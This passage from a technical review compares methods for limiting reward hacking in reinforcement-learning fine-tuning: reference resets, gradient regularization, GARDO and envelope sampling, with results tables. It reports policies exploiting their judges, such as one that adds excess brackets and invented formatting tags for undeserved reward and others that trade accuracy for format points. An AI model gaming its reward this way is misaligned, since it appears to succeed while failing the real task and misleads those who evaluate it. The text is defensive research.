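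Another option is to keep the penalty but move the reference. With reference resets, engineers train against a KL penalty for a set number of steps, make the current policy the new reference, and continue. In theory this only weakens the penalty, for the same reason as with repeated trust-region updates. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so the optimum after k stages is

πₖ ∝ π₀ · exp(k·r/β),

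which is also the optimum of a single stage at β/k. Unlike most trust-region methods in control, these resets bring in no fresh data to correct the proxy.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, using a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained one 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at β = 0.06 with a fixed reference, and another at β = 0.3 with the reference reset every 200 steps. After 1,200 steps, the second model had completed six stages, equivalent to a single stage at β = 0.05. The two models then received similar proxy rewards, as the formula predicts, but the model with resets received a significantly higher gold reward.

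The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

| Model | Before training | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

No fixed β worked as well as the resets on Pythia 1B. Lowering β to β/2, β/3 and so on when resets would have happened worked better than a constant β, but still not as well as the resets. Since the ideal solutions are the same, the difference must come from the path training takes toward them.

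Ackermann and colleagues looked for an explanation in the gradient, the vector of changes to the network's weights that would raise the expected proxy reward fastest. Its length jumped after each reset and fell late in the stage, once the proxy reward had leveled off. The reward model's error on the policy's current responses fell at the same time, so the next stage began where the proxy was more accurate. Longer stages worked better, which fits this account. The researchers suggest that resets may also outperform a declining β for the simpler reason that each new reference keeps the policy near a good region it has already found.

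### Flat optima and accurate proxies

If a small gradient goes with an accurate proxy, training can aim for one directly. Gradient regularization drops the KL term and maximizes

expected proxy reward − γ · ‖gradient‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This favors flat optima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the expected reward. The theoretical link to proxy accuracy has three steps.

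The first step is the established result that penalizing the gradient leads training toward flat optima. The second applies to a policy that draws a continuous action, such as a motor's torque, from a Gaussian distribution of fixed width. Changing the policy's weights shifts its average action, so if the reward barely changes when the weights do, it also barely changes when the action shifts slightly. Similar actions will then rarely have very different proxy rewards.

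The last step assumes that the true reward cannot change abruptly. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance, two actions within a distance δ of each other differ in true reward by at most Lδ. When their proxy rewards differ by some larger amount K, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. Ackermann and colleagues prove that such pairs raise the reward model's average loss in predicting preferences, compared with the loss of the true reward, by at least

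2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P,

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and P is the probability that the policy produces such a pair. If K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the extra loss is at least 0.022. Flatter optima have fewer such pairs, which removes this source of error.

The proof does not cover language models, which choose discrete tokens and whose responses have no natural measure of distance between them. The assumption about the true reward is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that distance in meaning might be suitable for some tasks.

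Although a sharp peak in the proxy reward implies an error, a flat region can also be wrong. The researchers say that gradient regularization could cause exploitation if the proxy had flat, incorrect optima, though they did not observe this and knew of no such proxy. A judge with a maximum score might be one. Most of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained with non-reasoning judges eventually reached the top score of 9 but scored badly under the gold standard. When every response gets the same score, changing the responses' probabilities doesn't change the average score, so the gradient is zero and the gradient penalty has no effect.

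### Experiments with gradient regularization

To estimate how the gradient's length changes, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. Both computations use the same responses, so the estimate adds little time. In one experiment, each policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

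Ackermann and colleagues compared the method against a KL penalty and against no regularization, using Qwen2.5 models. The instruction-following column gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference response. The other columns give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, after training with either a rule-based checker or a 1.5-billion-parameter judge.

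| Training | Instructions, 3B | Checker, 0.5B | Checker, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 44.2 | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 52.8 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2 | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The effect of the KL penalty depended on the source of the reward. With the rule-based checker, it reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, it kept the larger model from collapsing. Although the judge had access to the correct answer, the unregularized 0.5-billion-parameter policy still learned to get undeserved reward from it by adding excess brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient norm increased as this exploitation began.

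Gradient regularization did best in every column, but its margin over the KL penalty on mathematics may be overstated. The researchers did not tune either penalty's strength for those tasks, and they tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and for unregularized training but apparently only one for the KL penalty. On instruction following, where they tuned both penalties, they ran the whole process three times with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points each time. Reference resets beat both in one run, and Ackermann and colleagues found that resets did slightly better when the reward model was most accurate.

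Even the rule-based reward could be exploited, because it combined several scores. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, while following the required format earned up to 3. Without regularization, the smaller model optimized for the format at the expense of accuracy. It followed the format slightly less well with gradient regularization, but answered more problems correctly.

A similar imbalance appeared on MATH, a harder set of problems. Without regularization, accuracy on the problems hardest for the starting model rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With gradient regularization, it reached 16.2%. The researchers describe the decline as a form of reward hacking in which training favors easy problems, but it does not fit the usual meaning of proxy exploitation because the checker did not misjudge any answers.

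### Penalizing only doubtful samples

A KL penalty applies to good and bad responses alike. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies it only where the proxy looks untrustworthy when training text-to-image models. The method ranks the images in each batch by proxy reward and by two other reward models. If an image beats 95% of the batch according to the proxy, but only 30% and 40% according to the others, an average of 35%, its uncertainty score is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. The KL penalty applies only to the images with the highest scores, about 10% of the batch.

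GARDO also resets the reference when the policy has moved a set distance from it, or after a maximum number of steps. To preserve variety, it gives extra weight to above-average images that differ from the others for the same prompt.

The researchers tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In one task, the proxy was GenEval, a program that checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colors and positions. The table compares GenEval scores with scores from HPSv3, a model of human preferences not used in training, and a measure of variety. All runs lasted 2,000 steps.

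| Training | Proxy (GenEval) | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Fixed KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the variety term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached the same proxy reward as training without a penalty and lowered the HPSv3 score much less. It still scored below the starting model on HPSv3, whereas training with the fixed penalty scored above the starting model. The results in the table look more like a better compromise between efficiency and protection than the reconciliation that He and colleagues describe. They also report good results on Aesthetic and ImageReward, but GARDO uses these two models to detect uncertain images, so they are less independent evidence than HPSv3.

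GARDO had its clearest advantage over a fixed penalty on behavior that the starting model almost never produced. After training with GARDO on images of one to nine objects, the model drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 27% for a fixed penalty of 0.01, 9% for one of 0.04, and 1% for the starting model. Like the uncertainty penalties in model-based control, GARDO fails when the models used to estimate uncertainty make the same mistake, because the image then gets a low uncertainty score and no penalty.

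He and colleagues also found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation encourages exploitation. When all the images for a prompt have nearly the same score, the division magnifies tiny differences that may be noise. In the GenEval task without a penalty, removing the division raised HPSv3 slightly, from 6.73 to 6.91. The division may also help explain why penalties of up to 0.1 had so little effect in Liu and colleagues' study, which used it, while a penalty of 0.05 had a large effect in Ackermann and colleagues' study, which did not. As scores bunch together, the division enlarges the reward signal but leaves the KL penalty unchanged. The two studies also used different tasks and judges, so this is only one possible reason.

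### Expert labels where the policy would go

Envelope sampling corrects the proxy before optimization begins. It keeps the KL penalty but changes which outputs experts label. Dandapanthula and colleagues, who developed the method, used it to choose the eight notes that prevented most of the invented vital signs in their clinical experiment.

A simple model explains why labels on ordinary output miss the error. Suppose there is one good output and K bad ones, and the reference policy produces a bad one with probability ε, split evenly among the K. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for each bad one, but the judge gives the bad ones a positive score. An expert label corrects the judge only on the exact output the expert saw.

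If there are K = 100 possible bad outputs with a total probability of ε = 1%, and the judge gives each a score of 1, a sample of 1,000 ordinary outputs would contain about ten bad ones. Having experts label that sample would leave at least 90 or so of the judge's errors uncorrected. With a weak penalty, even one remaining error is too many. At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the probability of an uncorrected bad output by exp(10) before normalization. If experts have labeled the other 99, the probability of the last one rises from 0.01% to 69%.

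Experts therefore have to see all 100 bad outputs. Each has a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference policy, so finding them all takes about 52,000 labels on average. If all 101 outputs were equally likely, it would take about 520. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that envelope sampling needs on the order of K · log K labels in this model, and that no other way of choosing samples can do fundamentally better. Sampling from the reference policy needs about 1/ε times as many.

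To find where the optimized policy might go, the method considers the exponential tilt of every reward function within a set distance of the judge's scores. It takes the highest probability that any tilt gives each output, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. The resulting distribution, called the envelope, minimizes the largest density ratio of any tilt relative to the labeled sample.

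Engineers first optimize a policy against the uncorrected judge. They then sample from that policy and randomly discard some of its most probable outputs, so that rare ones make up more of the sample. Labeling the policy's output directly would be simpler, but could miss the judge's smaller errors. If the judge gave one bad output a score of 2 and the other bad outputs a score of 1, the optimized policy at β = 0.1 would produce the first about 22,000 times as often as any of the others. Experts would correct that error, and the next round of training would exploit the remaining ones.

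The trivia experiment with a flattering judge closely matched the theory. It covered 58 questions, and each label corrected the judge's score for one of the two possible answers. After 256 labels on ordinary samples, the optimized model was still wrong more than 33% of the time. After 256 labels on envelope samples, its error rate was 2.1%, below the original model's 3.1%. Collecting labels for all 116 answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

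Real corrections can spread further than they do in this model. In the clinical experiment, the labels were used to revise the judge's instructions, so one example of invented vital signs could correct the scores of many similar notes. The notes' average quality then rose slightly during training, to 0.658, instead of falling.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the judge's scores, and Dandapanthula and colleagues say engineers typically cannot verify this. If the distance is too small, the envelope may give little probability to the outputs that the judge overrates most.
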